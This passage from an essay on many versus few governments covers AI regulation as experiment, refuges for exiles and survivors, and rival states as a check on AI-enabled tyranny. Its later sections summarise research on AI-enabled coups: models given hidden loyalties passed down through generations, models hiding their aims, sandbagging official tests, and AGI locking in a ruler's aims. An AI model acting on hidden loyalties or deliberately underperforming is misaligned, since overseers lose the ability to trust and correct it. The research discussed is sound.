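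Rivalry between European states also led to wars, and the Thirty Years' War alone killed millions of people in central Europe between 1618 and 1648. Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that constant fighting made European rulers unusually good at developing gunpowder weapons, which they then used to conquer other continents. Rivalry did encourage experiments, but many of them were with ways of killing people, and the rest of the world had no say in whether to take part.

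### AI law as an experiment under way

Governments now have different rules on AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the EU's AI Act as sorting systems by how risky their use is and borrowing heavily from product safety law. In the United States, the states lead and the federal government plays a secondary role, according to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated decisions. California followed in 2025 with a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. China has national rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, while local governments try out their own policies. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022.

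Much of this variation has yet to take effect. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Colorado's legislature had already delayed its law from February to June 2026. Until such duties apply, researchers cannot compare places that have them with places without them.

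It is unsettled whether US states can keep setting their own AI rules. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states keep their powers unless Congress or the courts take them away.

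Companies object that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and the objection has some force, since a start-up cannot afford as many lawyers as Google can. But Wu notes that technology companies also use differences between jurisdictions to their advantage. A good federal law that replaced the state laws would make the rules simpler, though it would sacrifice some learning. Removing the state laws without passing a federal one would end the experiments without creating a national rule.

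The laws already in force may provide less evidence than their number suggests. New York's law on advanced AI, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's normally gives them 15 days. This difference may reveal little, because the same few companies fall under both laws, and a company that has reported an incident to New York has little reason to delay reporting it to California. Developers also tend to sell much the same model everywhere, so a strict state and a lax one may have equally safe systems. Rules on how people use AI, for example in hiring or schools, offer better comparisons because most of their effects occur in the jurisdiction that adopts them.

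Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, creating an unusually clean natural experiment. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Their first study, in 2023, found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. A larger study in 2024 found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. The findings changed within a year even though the ban was sudden, the neighbouring countries were similar and daily data were available. They also concerned productivity, so they do not show whether the ban achieved its purpose of protecting privacy.

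So far governments have probably learned more about what they can administer than about what makes AI safe. The European Commission proposed its delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, which is a useful warning to any country planning a similar law. But industry had also lobbied for a delay, and European leaders feared falling behind, so the postponement is poor evidence that the duties themselves were a mistake.

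### Whether the results can arrive in time

The Chinese trials that Wang and Yang studied lasted 2.25 years on average. Leading AI companies now replace their best models within months, so a trial of that length would often produce results about systems that few people still used. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors similarly criticize regulation in general for concentrating on the later stages of an AI system's life, after design choices have spread and become hard to reverse.

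Some experiments could produce findings that remain useful through many generations of AI. They would test whether companies report accidents honestly, whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, and whether inspection agencies can recruit competent staff. The answers depend on people and organisations, so they change slowly.

A rule's effect on rare disasters is harder to measure. Suppose a rule cuts a country's yearly risk of a serious AI disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 4,700 country-years of data with the rule, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With fifty countries in each group, that would take 94 years. The countries would also have to stay comparable, and the technology would have to stay the same, for that whole period.

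Less serious incidents are much more frequent, and airlines and their regulators have long used near misses to find faults before a crash. The reports that California and New York require could serve the same purpose for AI if companies are candid and governments share them. This works only if minor incidents have the same causes as catastrophes, which nobody has established for AI.

Near misses would be the only acceptable way to learn about a disaster that crosses borders. The harm from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 spread beyond the laboratory and beyond a single state. Brandeis defended experiments that did not put the rest of the country at risk, so his argument does not cover letting some countries try an experiment whose failure could injure every country.

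## Refuge: places beyond a regime's reach

People who live under a failed experiment in government suffer its effects until it ends or they escape. To escape, they need a refuge, a place beyond a regime's reach where people, ideas or institutions can survive. Gibbon complained that Rome's enemies had no refuge.

A refuge can save people fleeing a regime, ideas and practices that the regime forbids, or humanity after a global catastrophe, and each needs different conditions. Refugees need a way out, countries willing to admit them in large numbers, and protection from pursuit after they arrive. A forbidden book needs only one printer abroad and a way to get copies home, but a forbidden science also needs trained people to carry it on. Survivors of a global catastrophe need food, skills and isolation, and may have to turn newcomers away, so a country that suits them may be a poor refuge for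 people fleeing a regime.

### Leaving as a check on government

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Berlin in 1933, argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit puts pressure on a government by taking away taxpayers and skilled workers. It can also relieve pressure, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to go. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries and stopped pressing for better trains. A dictator may likewise be glad to see his critics emigrate. But in a later study of East Germany, Hirschman found that exit and voice can strengthen each other. When thousands fled through Hungary in 1989, their flight encouraged those who stayed to demonstrate.

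In an essay for the Cato Institute, Somin argues for "voting with your feet". A family that moves, unlike a single voter, decides which laws it will live under, so it has a better reason to study the alternatives. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, there would be nowhere to move to. Somin concedes that such a government might give people more choice on local matters by opening the borders between its provinces, but he doubts it would, since many governments restrict movement within their own territory. This concession matters more than he allows, because a poor farmer whom no rich country will admit today might have more real choices within a tolerant world state than among nearly two hundred closed countries, though the farmer could never escape the central government.

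The strength of this check depends on what leaving costs and on whether anyone will admit the person who leaves. Suppose that staying imposes a burden h, that an attempt to leave costs c whether or not it succeeds, and that the chance of admission somewhere is a. The attempt is worthwhile only if a × h is greater than c, so a government can impose a burden of up to

c ÷ a

before people try to go. If leaving costs a year's income and admission is certain, the limit is a year's income. If the chance of admission is one in ten, the limit rises to ten years' income, and if no country will admit the person, exit sets no limit at all.

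Some political philosophers have given exit a larger role, relying on free movement among communities to settle much of what others would settle with a theory of justice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that no single society could be best for everyone, and proposed a framework in which people found, join and leave communities as they wish. A community could impose strict rules because its members had chosen them. In Nozick's idealised model, free movement also protects people from exploitation, because communities compete for members and would lose anyone to whom they offered terms worth less than about what that person contributes. Nozick accepted that some central authority would have to enforce the framework and settle disputes between communities, so his proposal is closer to a system of common minimum rules than to a world with no common rules.

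Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), pictures a free society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Members must be free to leave an island, but no outside authority may reform how it treats those who stay. Kukathas distrusts such an authority because it could be wrong about justice and impose its mistake on every island. This is the worry about a single point of governance failure, applied to morality. He accepts that some islands may be harsh, even to children, and he considers members free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by doing so.

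### Who can leave, and who lets them in

Hume had objected to this kind of reasoning in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. We might as well claim that a man who wakes up aboard a ship consents to the captain's rule because he is free to jump into the sea.

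Children have even less choice. A community that controls their schooling may leave them unable to earn a living anywhere else by the time they are old enough to go. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin raised this objection in 2002 on behalf of girls, since the communities that treat women worst often give girls the least education and marry them off early. Moving is hard for adults too. At the end of 2024, the UN refugee agency counted about 123 million people who had fled their homes because of war, persecution or disorder, and roughly 60 per cent of them were still in their own country.

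A right to leave is worth little unless another country will admit the person leaving. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and to seek asylum in another, but it does not oblige any country to grant asylum.

In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss the Jews who were trying to leave Germany and Austria. Most expressed sympathy but declined to admit many more. Only the Dominican Republic offered to take a large number, and fewer than a thousand ever settled there. If each country had made its decision independently, with a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that no more than one would agree would have been below 1 per cent. But their refusals had shared causes. Many countries were short of jobs after the Depression, antisemitism was widespread, and each government feared that a generous offer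 would bring it all the refugees the others turned away.

The following May the liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Havana with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba admitted 28, and the United States and Canada refused the rest, so the ship went back to Europe. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands took them in, but each country could protect them only as long as it could defend itself. Germany conquered France, Belgium and the Netherlands within a year, and 254 of the passengers died in the Holocaust.

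### Ideas and the people who carry them

Ideas have escaped more easily than people. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth moves round the Sun, it kept him under house arrest and told its officials to refuse permission to print any of his books. He nevertheless finished *Two New Sciences*, on motion and the strength of materials. The Elzevir firm printed it in 1638 in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, and Galileo pretended in the dedication to be surprised by its publication. Copies were soon on sale in Rome. Galileo himself remained under arrest until he died in 1642.

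The book avoided the question of the Earth's motion, which probably made it easier for the Church to ignore. Writers might censor themselves even in a refuge. Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic, beyond the Inquisition's reach, when he learned of Galileo's condemnation, and he withheld a book that treated the Earth as moving.

A science needs people as well as publications, because much of what researchers know passes from teacher to student. The best measurement of the knowledge refugees brought with them comes from *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014), which followed émigré chemists and tracked American research in their fields. In April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants of Jewish descent, including university professors. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria,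 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them went on to work in the United States.

German chemists had led the world, so Americans might have moved into German specialities even if nobody had emigrated. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues compared American patenting in 60 patent classes where the émigrés had worked and 106 where only other German chemists had. They used about 1.4 million patents that American inventors received between 1920 and 1970. After 1933, American patenting rose 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

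The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. The researchers accounted for this by using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none could have chosen a speciality with American prospects in mind. This method gave an increase of 71 per cent, which suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields. That fits the history, since American universities hired biochemists but seldom Jewish organic chemists, and the chemical company DuPont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimated effect shrank most when the researchers allowed for existing trends in each class of patent, so its exact size is uncertain.

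Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields, and the émigrés' collaborators continued to patent in them through the 1950s. A few dozen refugees can evidently preserve and spread a branch of knowledge. But these were prominent scientists, whom a country had selfish reasons to admit. The United States took in more than 133,000 German Jews by 1944 but kept out many others. After the war began, it required guarantees that included large cash deposits, and barely 10 per cent of the Jews on its waiting lists could meet them.

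### Surviving a catastrophe

The third kind of refuge would keep some people alive through a disaster that killed most others. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) set the highest standard, complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which they call surface-independence. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. It would need its own food and enough people to repopulate the world, who would have to be inside already when disaster struck. An underground refuge would also overheat unless it could pass its waste heat into rock, ice or groundwater.

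No country is completely out of reach. As Turchin and Green point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, planes and ships can reach even an island. But a country has farms, factories and millions of people with varied skills, which no bunker could hold.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, was sceptical of purpose-built shelters. A shelter helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when others could not. Most of the disasters he considered would either kill the people in the refuge too or leave plenty of survivors outside it. Submarine crews and more than a hundred largely isolated peoples already serve as unplanned refuges. He thought refuges were most promising in a famine or social collapse, when one might hold together a group with food, tools and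 the right skills.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) assessed whole countries, using 152 documents about nuclear war, volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure. It found no place that could withstand all of these. Australia did best because it is remote, grows a large surplus of food and has several climates, but it depends on trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target. Helpful qualities also conflict. Industry lets a country make its own spare parts, but a country with little modern technology loses less when the power fails. The review mostly counted what earlier authors had mentioned, so its ranking is only a rough guide.

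Together with Beckstead's categories, it suggests the following:

| Catastrophe | Could a separate territory survive? |
|---|---|
| Tyranny or collapse in one country | Yes, if it can defend itself |
| Pandemic | Often, if it closes its borders early |
| Nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption | Most likely in food-growing countries of the southern hemisphere |
| Long worldwide failure of electricity | Most likely where farming depends least on machines and fertiliser |
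| Very long-lasting damage to the climate or atmosphere | Little advantage, since the damage outlasts any shelter |
| A hostile AI more powerful than any government | Probably not, since it could pursue the survivors |
| Worldwide tyranny | No separate territory would exist |

Beckstead's judgement on AI concerns a system that seeks out survivors. Jehn and colleagues did not review AI takeover. An AI accident that crippled power grids without pursuing anyone would be more like the other infrastructure failures, and some countries could survive it.

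Covid-19 was a test of the idea, though far milder than most of these disasters. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) examines China and Western Australia, neither of which is an island. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 255 in the United States. China reported 0.39, a figure that outsiders doubted, though nobody disputed that deaths had been few. Both succeeded by restricting entry, and China also confined people to their homes on a scale that critics called a human rights tragedy. A refuge of this kind gives its government time, which the government must use to protect people before reopening. Western Australia reopened in March 2022 with most of its people vaccinated. When China lifted its restrictions that December, many of its oldest people were not fully vaccinated, and more than a million people died within about two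 months, according to several estimates.

Survival refuges are a weaker argument for having many jurisdictions than other kinds of refuge are, because a world government could also build bunkers and keep its provinces well stocked. But someone must have the authority to close a border against the central government's wishes, as Western Australia did. When the businessman Clive Palmer challenged the closure in court, the federal government supported him at first but later withdrew, and the High Court upheld the state's power. The closures also show that one kind of refuge can conflict badly with another. Australia left tens of thousands of its citizens stranded abroad, and for more than eighteen months it forbade most residents to leave without permission.

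*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a paper on settlements in space, gives a formula for what a survival refuge is worth. If Pr(E) is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside, and q is the chance that the refuge survives given that the catastrophe happens, the refuge reduces the risk of extinction by

Pr(E) × q.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) explains that a space station that depends on cargo from Earth is not a refuge from a collapse on Earth, even if it has run perfectly for decades. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise end humanity, and a refuge has a 10 per cent chance of preserving humanity through it, the refuge reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Preventing one in ten such catastrophes would reduce that risk by the same amount and would also save everybody outside the refuge.

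### Repression across borders

Distance protects people fleeing a government less than it did in Gibbon's day. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports that Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 126 physical attacks, abductions, detentions and similar acts against exiles in 2025, and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total, have tried to silence critics abroad. Freedom House found incidents in 107 host countries and thinks that its database, which relies on public reports, probably contains only a small fraction of all cases.

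Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents in 2025, and these usually need the help of officials in the host country. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them for more than a decade. Other countries had offered to resettle the men, but Thailand had them in custody and did not let them go there. A Thai minister said that sending them back had spared Thailand retaliation from China.

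Shared institutions can extend a government's reach too. Interpol circulates its members' requests to find wanted people. Each year, 45 staff review more than 10,000 of the most serious requests, and they generally presume that the requests are reasonable. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked 11 of the year's incidents to Interpol. El Salvador used it to pursue two human rights lawyers in Spain, who faced extradition proceedings before Spain granted them asylum in 2026. Under a global regime with its own police, a fugitive would have no other government to ask for protection.

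AI makes it cheaper to monitor exiles. Secret police used to need informers who knew a community and its language, but a language model can now read thousands of people's posts. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users described building a tool to scan social media for protests in Western countries and report them to Chinese security agencies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool.

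Host governments can do a lot to protect exiles. French police moved the founder of a group that exposes abuses in Russian prisons between safe houses until they had arrested the suspects in an apparent plot to kill him. Most exiles are never physically attacked, and even if the true number of incidents were many times the recorded number, it would be small compared with the world's tens of millions of refugees. But one abduction can frighten a whole community into silence, and the count excludes hacking, online threats and pressure on relatives at home. Protection is also unreliable. In 2025 the United States punished Thai officials for returning the Uyghurs to China, but it also deported a Russian dissident, whom Russia promptly arrested.

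### If governments no longer need workers

Surveillance makes a refuge less safe, and AI might also remove a government's reasons for offering one. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that modern states build schools, keep honest courts and tolerate free speech largely because educated, productive citizens bring in revenue. Rulers who get their revenue from oil have less reason to do so, which is part of what economists call the resource curse. If AI did most work, governments would draw their income from the companies that own it, and governments everywhere would have less reason to invest in people. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and extend it to the army and the courts, which now need many people to cooperate.

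Hirschman's emigrants had influence because the state lost something when they left, and Nozick's communities competed for members because members were useful. A person whose work is worth almost nothing could gain almost nothing from such competition. The 1930s are a partial precedent, because unemployment made many governments see refugees as a burden.

Full automation could make it easier in one respect for people to leave a country. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after about 2.7 million people had left in twelve years and taken their skills with them. A government that did not need workers would have less reason to lock them in, although it might still fear what exiles would say about it. Under full automation, people would have more difficulty getting into another country than leaving their own.

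Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is fixed, and evidence from oil states supports their view. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 of oil revenue per citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per person, but child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea improved far more slowly. A ruler's choices evidently matter even when income does not depend on workers. But states that are generous to their citizens may not be generous to foreigners. The Gulf monarchies admit millions of foreigners because they need workers, and give very few of them citizenship.

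Another reply is that the premise may be wrong. The optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expect most people to work alongside AI instead of losing their jobs to it. *Position* (2026) accepts the danger and urges governments to pass a tax on the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The timing is sensible, but the tax would itself give governments income that does not depend on workers, so whether it protected citizens would depend largely on whether voters kept control of how it was spent.

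Countries have also admitted refugees for reasons other than labour, including religion, family ties, law and rivalry. During the Cold War the United States welcomed people who fled communist countries, partly because their flight embarrassed those countries' governments. If AI made countries much richer, supporting a refugee would also cost them a smaller share of their income. But at Evian the non-economic motives were too weak to outweigh the fear that refugees would be a burden, and people whose labour had no economic value would have to rely entirely on such motives.

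### Sheltering people who evade a justified ban

A border that protects dissidents also protects criminals. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, lived in Argentina for ten years until Israeli agents abducted him in 1960. Like Galileo's printer, a company evading a sensible restriction on dangerous research would value a host government that did not take orders from the authority imposing the ban.

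Extradition law offers a partial answer. Countries usually hand over a suspect only if the act is a crime in both places, and many refuse when the offence is political. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide does not count as a political crime for extradition. Common minimum rules on AI could similarly deny shelter for a few named activities and leave asylum intact for everything else. Governments would try to abuse these exceptions. Thailand deported the activist Y Quynh Bdap to Vietnam in November 2025 to face terrorism charges that, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, are politically motivated. The list of activities would therefore have to be short, and the host country's courts would have to examine the evidence.

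A host country could also give asylum to an AI researcher without letting the researcher continue a forbidden project, and a project that needs a large data centre is hard to hide. But a finished model is a file, which someone can copy and carry across a border more easily than Galileo's manuscript. Ideas are the easiest thing to save from a tyranny because they are easy to copy and move, and this would also make a dangerous model hard to contain if even one country with enough computing power were willing to run it.

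## Counterweight: rival governments as a check on AI-enabled tyranny

Asylum rescues some of a tyrant's victims but leaves him in power. Rival governments might defeat him in war, refuse to sell him what he needs, or weaken his officials' loyalty by showing them that people live better elsewhere. The economist Bryan Caplan made the fullest case for this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

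Caplan uses "totalitarian" to mean a regime that sets out to remake human nature, and so controls the press, the economy and private life as well as the government. He uses estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Mao's China 65 million. Ordinary dictatorships are less ambitious and have generally lasted longer.

### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

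Nazi Germany lasted only twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died in 1953, as did China after Mao died in 1976. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief, and concludes that most of the evidence points to bad luck. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A totalitarian regime has little to fear from its own people while its leaders stay committed to it.
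2. Such regimes have ended or softened because foreign armies defeated them, or because new leaders no longer believed in them.
3. New leaders lost their belief largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, but then it falls behind its rivals.
4. A totalitarian world state would have no foreign armies to fear, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone.
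5. New technology could keep sceptics out of the leadership, or keep a leader alive indefinitely.

In support of the first step, Caplan notes that communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives ordinary people more credit, listing resistance, war and failed succession as typical causes of these regimes' downfall. Crowds did help bring down the governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. But Soviet tanks had ended an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send them, which fits Caplan's view that the leader's beliefs matter most.

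Foreign armies are a less reliable check than Hitler's defeat suggests. Caplan himself thinks Hitler could have remained dictator for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. In 1979 Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda, but both regimes had attacked their neighbours first. Foreign governments may even take a tyrant's side. China, the United States and many other countries voted to let the ousted Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, because they opposed Vietnam and its Soviet ally.

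The influence of freer countries is harder to trace. One sign of it is that Deng Xiaoping toured Japan and Singapore in 1978, just before he began China's economic reforms. North Korea is the most awkward case for Caplan. Its rulers have kept out foreign influence and twice passed power from father to son. As he would expect, the country has fallen far behind neighboring South Korea, which is many times richer, but nuclear weapons and Chinese support protect it from the conquest he thought would eventually follow. There are also very few cases to learn from, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one.

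Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He says that all these figures are guesses. The gap between the last two exaggerates how much protection separate countries give, because a totalitarian world government could hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are now, so the 0.1 per cent is low almost by definition. The 25 per cent is more informative, because it means he expects about a quarter of possible world governments to end in lasting totalitarianism. It also implies that he puts the chance of a single world government at one in five or less, since 0.25 × 0.2 already accounts for the whole 5 per cent.

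### How AI could replace successors and supporters

Caplan wrote before the recent advances in AI, and he worried about brain scans, genetic tests and life-extending drugs. He thought better surveillance would add little, because fear already kept the public quiet and the real danger to the regime came from hidden sceptics in the party.

AI could solve a tyrant's succession problem more directly. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a ruler could record his aims in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and leave it to run the government after his death. An AGI is an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. A human successor may come to doubt the founder's beliefs, but an AGI could store exact copies of its original version in many places, regularly check itself against them, and reverse any change in its aims. The paper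 concludes that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years. It assumes that developers will know how to make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it, and that no rival would have enough economic or military power to overthrow the institution.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an article by Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, suggests that defence might one day become permanently easier than attack, especially between star systems, so whoever first held a star system could hold it indefinitely. That would protect a world tyranny from rebels, but if several independent powers had settled space, it would also protect them from one another. The number of powers at the start would therefore matter a great deal.

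AI could also free a living ruler from depending on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. More than two hundred coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies seldom had them, because soldiers there were loyal to the constitution and expected their comrades to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI that surpasses human experts could let a small group seize power without relying on soldiers, officials or workers.

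A leader could openly replace people with AI that obeys him. A president who commands the armed forces might insist that robot soldiers follow his orders, and their designers might never decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. He would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. If workers went on strike in protest, more AI could do their jobs.

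The head of an AI company could instead act in secret, by telling the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the generation after that. By the time an army bought AI descended from these models, the loyalty might be too well hidden for the army's tests to find. Researchers have already shown on a small scale that a model can hide its aims until it has a chance to act on them. Davidson and his co-authors thought in 2025 that doing this to a major model unnoticed would still be very difficult, but would become easier as AI took over the work of AI developers.

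A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI to themselves. It could help them plan a takeover, break into the army's computers or develop weapons in a factory with no human workers to report the plotters. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI began to improve itself quickly, a few months' lead could be an enormous advantage.

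Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if rapid progress made the leading AI country far stronger than all the others, whoever seized power there might effectively control the rest of the world.

### What foreign governments could notice and do

Foreign governments would have the best chance of noticing a leader who was openly automating the army or the civil service. Satellites can photograph bases and factories, large contracts leave records, and dismissed officers talk. But other countries would have to act early, because they could stop selling chips, suspend alliances or support the opposition, but none of these measures would make robot soldiers defect. Foreign leaders backed Boris Yeltsin against the Moscow coup of August 1991, but he survived mainly because troops would not storm the parliament building.

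A secret loyalty would be much harder to find. Davidson and colleagues say that auditors need access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it, and few companies would give all this to a foreign state. A government that ran its own copy of the model could at least test it, and would have good reason to, since the hidden loyalty might threaten that government too. But the government would probably fail to find the loyalty if the company's AI was far ahead of its own.

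Buying from several suppliers is a more promising defence because it works even if nobody finds the hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armies do this, and that the suppliers use AI from different developers. Allies could likewise each develop some military AI of their own, so that a plotter who controlled one country's forces would still face its allies' forces.

Outsiders can only partly detect exclusive access to powerful AI. They can see a data centre and estimate its electricity use, but not what it is computing, and plotters could tell a model to do badly on official tests. Governments with their own advanced AI would have a better idea of what was possible and would be harder to overpower. Countries that supply chips or the machines that make them could also apply pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced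 chips, so the Netherlands could slow the growth of any project that relied on new ones. It could not switch off chips already in use, so this pressure would work better against a gradual build-up than a sudden coup.

Countries could also agree to share control. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan. But Congress cut off most cooperation on atomic weapons in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. The British had little to bargain with, because the Americans had all the bombs and the factories that made them.

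### Whether rivals combine in time

Even governments that notice a bid for domination may not unite against it. The usual form of balance-of-power theory, one of the most influential ideas in international relations, predicts that they will, and that no country will therefore come to dominate a group of independent states. Scholars developed the theory mainly from the history of modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and later Germany in both world wars.

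Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, assembled eight case studies from outside modern Europe to see whether the theory holds more widely. The history of six of them went roughly as follows:

| States | Did they combine? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Middle East, 900–600 BC | Repeatedly, but their alliances broke up | Assyria dominated the region until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
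| Greek cities facing Persia, fifth century BC | Some did, while others stayed neutral or helped Persia | The allied cities defeated the invasion of 480–479 BC |
| The eastern Mediterranean, about 200 BC | Several asked Rome for help against Macedon and the Seleucid empire | Rome came to dominate them all |
| Northern India, 600–232 BC | Seldom for long | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire covering most of India |
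| China before 221 BC | Repeatedly, but the state of Qin bribed and divided them | Qin conquered every rival |
| East Asia, AD 1300–1900 | Rarely, since most neighbours accepted China's seniority | China remained the leading power until the nineteenth century |

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) concluded from the same research that the theory is not a general law. Threatened states often tried to balance the strongest one, but many tried too late or left the fighting to others. Some also misjudged where the danger lay. The Greeks who called in Rome were more afraid of Macedon and could not have known that their protector would become the greater threat.

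The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded that its stronger forms did not fit the evidence but that there was a case for a weaker one, according to Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*. Some dominant powers also leave other governments in place. Qin abolished its rivals, but Korea and Vietnam mostly governed themselves while paying tribute to China. A world with one dominant power could therefore still contain independent governments, which might be enough to prevent a permanent tyranny.

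Balancing may be more likely among three great powers. Motin (2024) studied the Hellenistic kingdoms of the third century BC and two periods when three states divided China, and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, but that when one of the three suddenly declined, the other two rushed to seize what they could. Both Chinese periods ended when a dynasty that had taken over one of the strongest states reunited the country, in 280 and 589. In China, rivalry among three states therefore delayed domination for only a few decades each time.

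Two other things often limited conquerors. New powers arrived from outside, as Rome did in Greece, and rulers had trouble governing distant provinces through officials they could not watch. Neither would help much against a country that led the world in AI, because no new power can arrive from outside a system that covers the whole earth, and loyal AI could govern the provinces. Such a country might also face less resistance at first. Jack Levy and William Thompson found in 2010 that European states had readily allied against the strongest army on the continent but not against the leading naval and trading power. A country that sells useful AI and claims no one's land would look more like the trading power until late in its rise.

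### When foreign threats help a ruler

Rivals can also give a would-be tyrant a reason for secrecy and special powers. The United States built the atomic bomb partly from fear that Germany would build one first. The project cost about $2 billion, most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing nearly two weeks after he became president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect similar pressure with military AI. Generals who thought a rival was about to overtake them might deploy AI systems without settling whose orders the systems would refuse, and might dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative.

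Foreign threats have sometimes made governments more democratic. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, partly because of what they had done in the war. But governments had needed those people to fight and make weapons. If AI did the fighting and the work, war would still give rulers a reason for secrecy, but ordinary people would have much less to bargain with.

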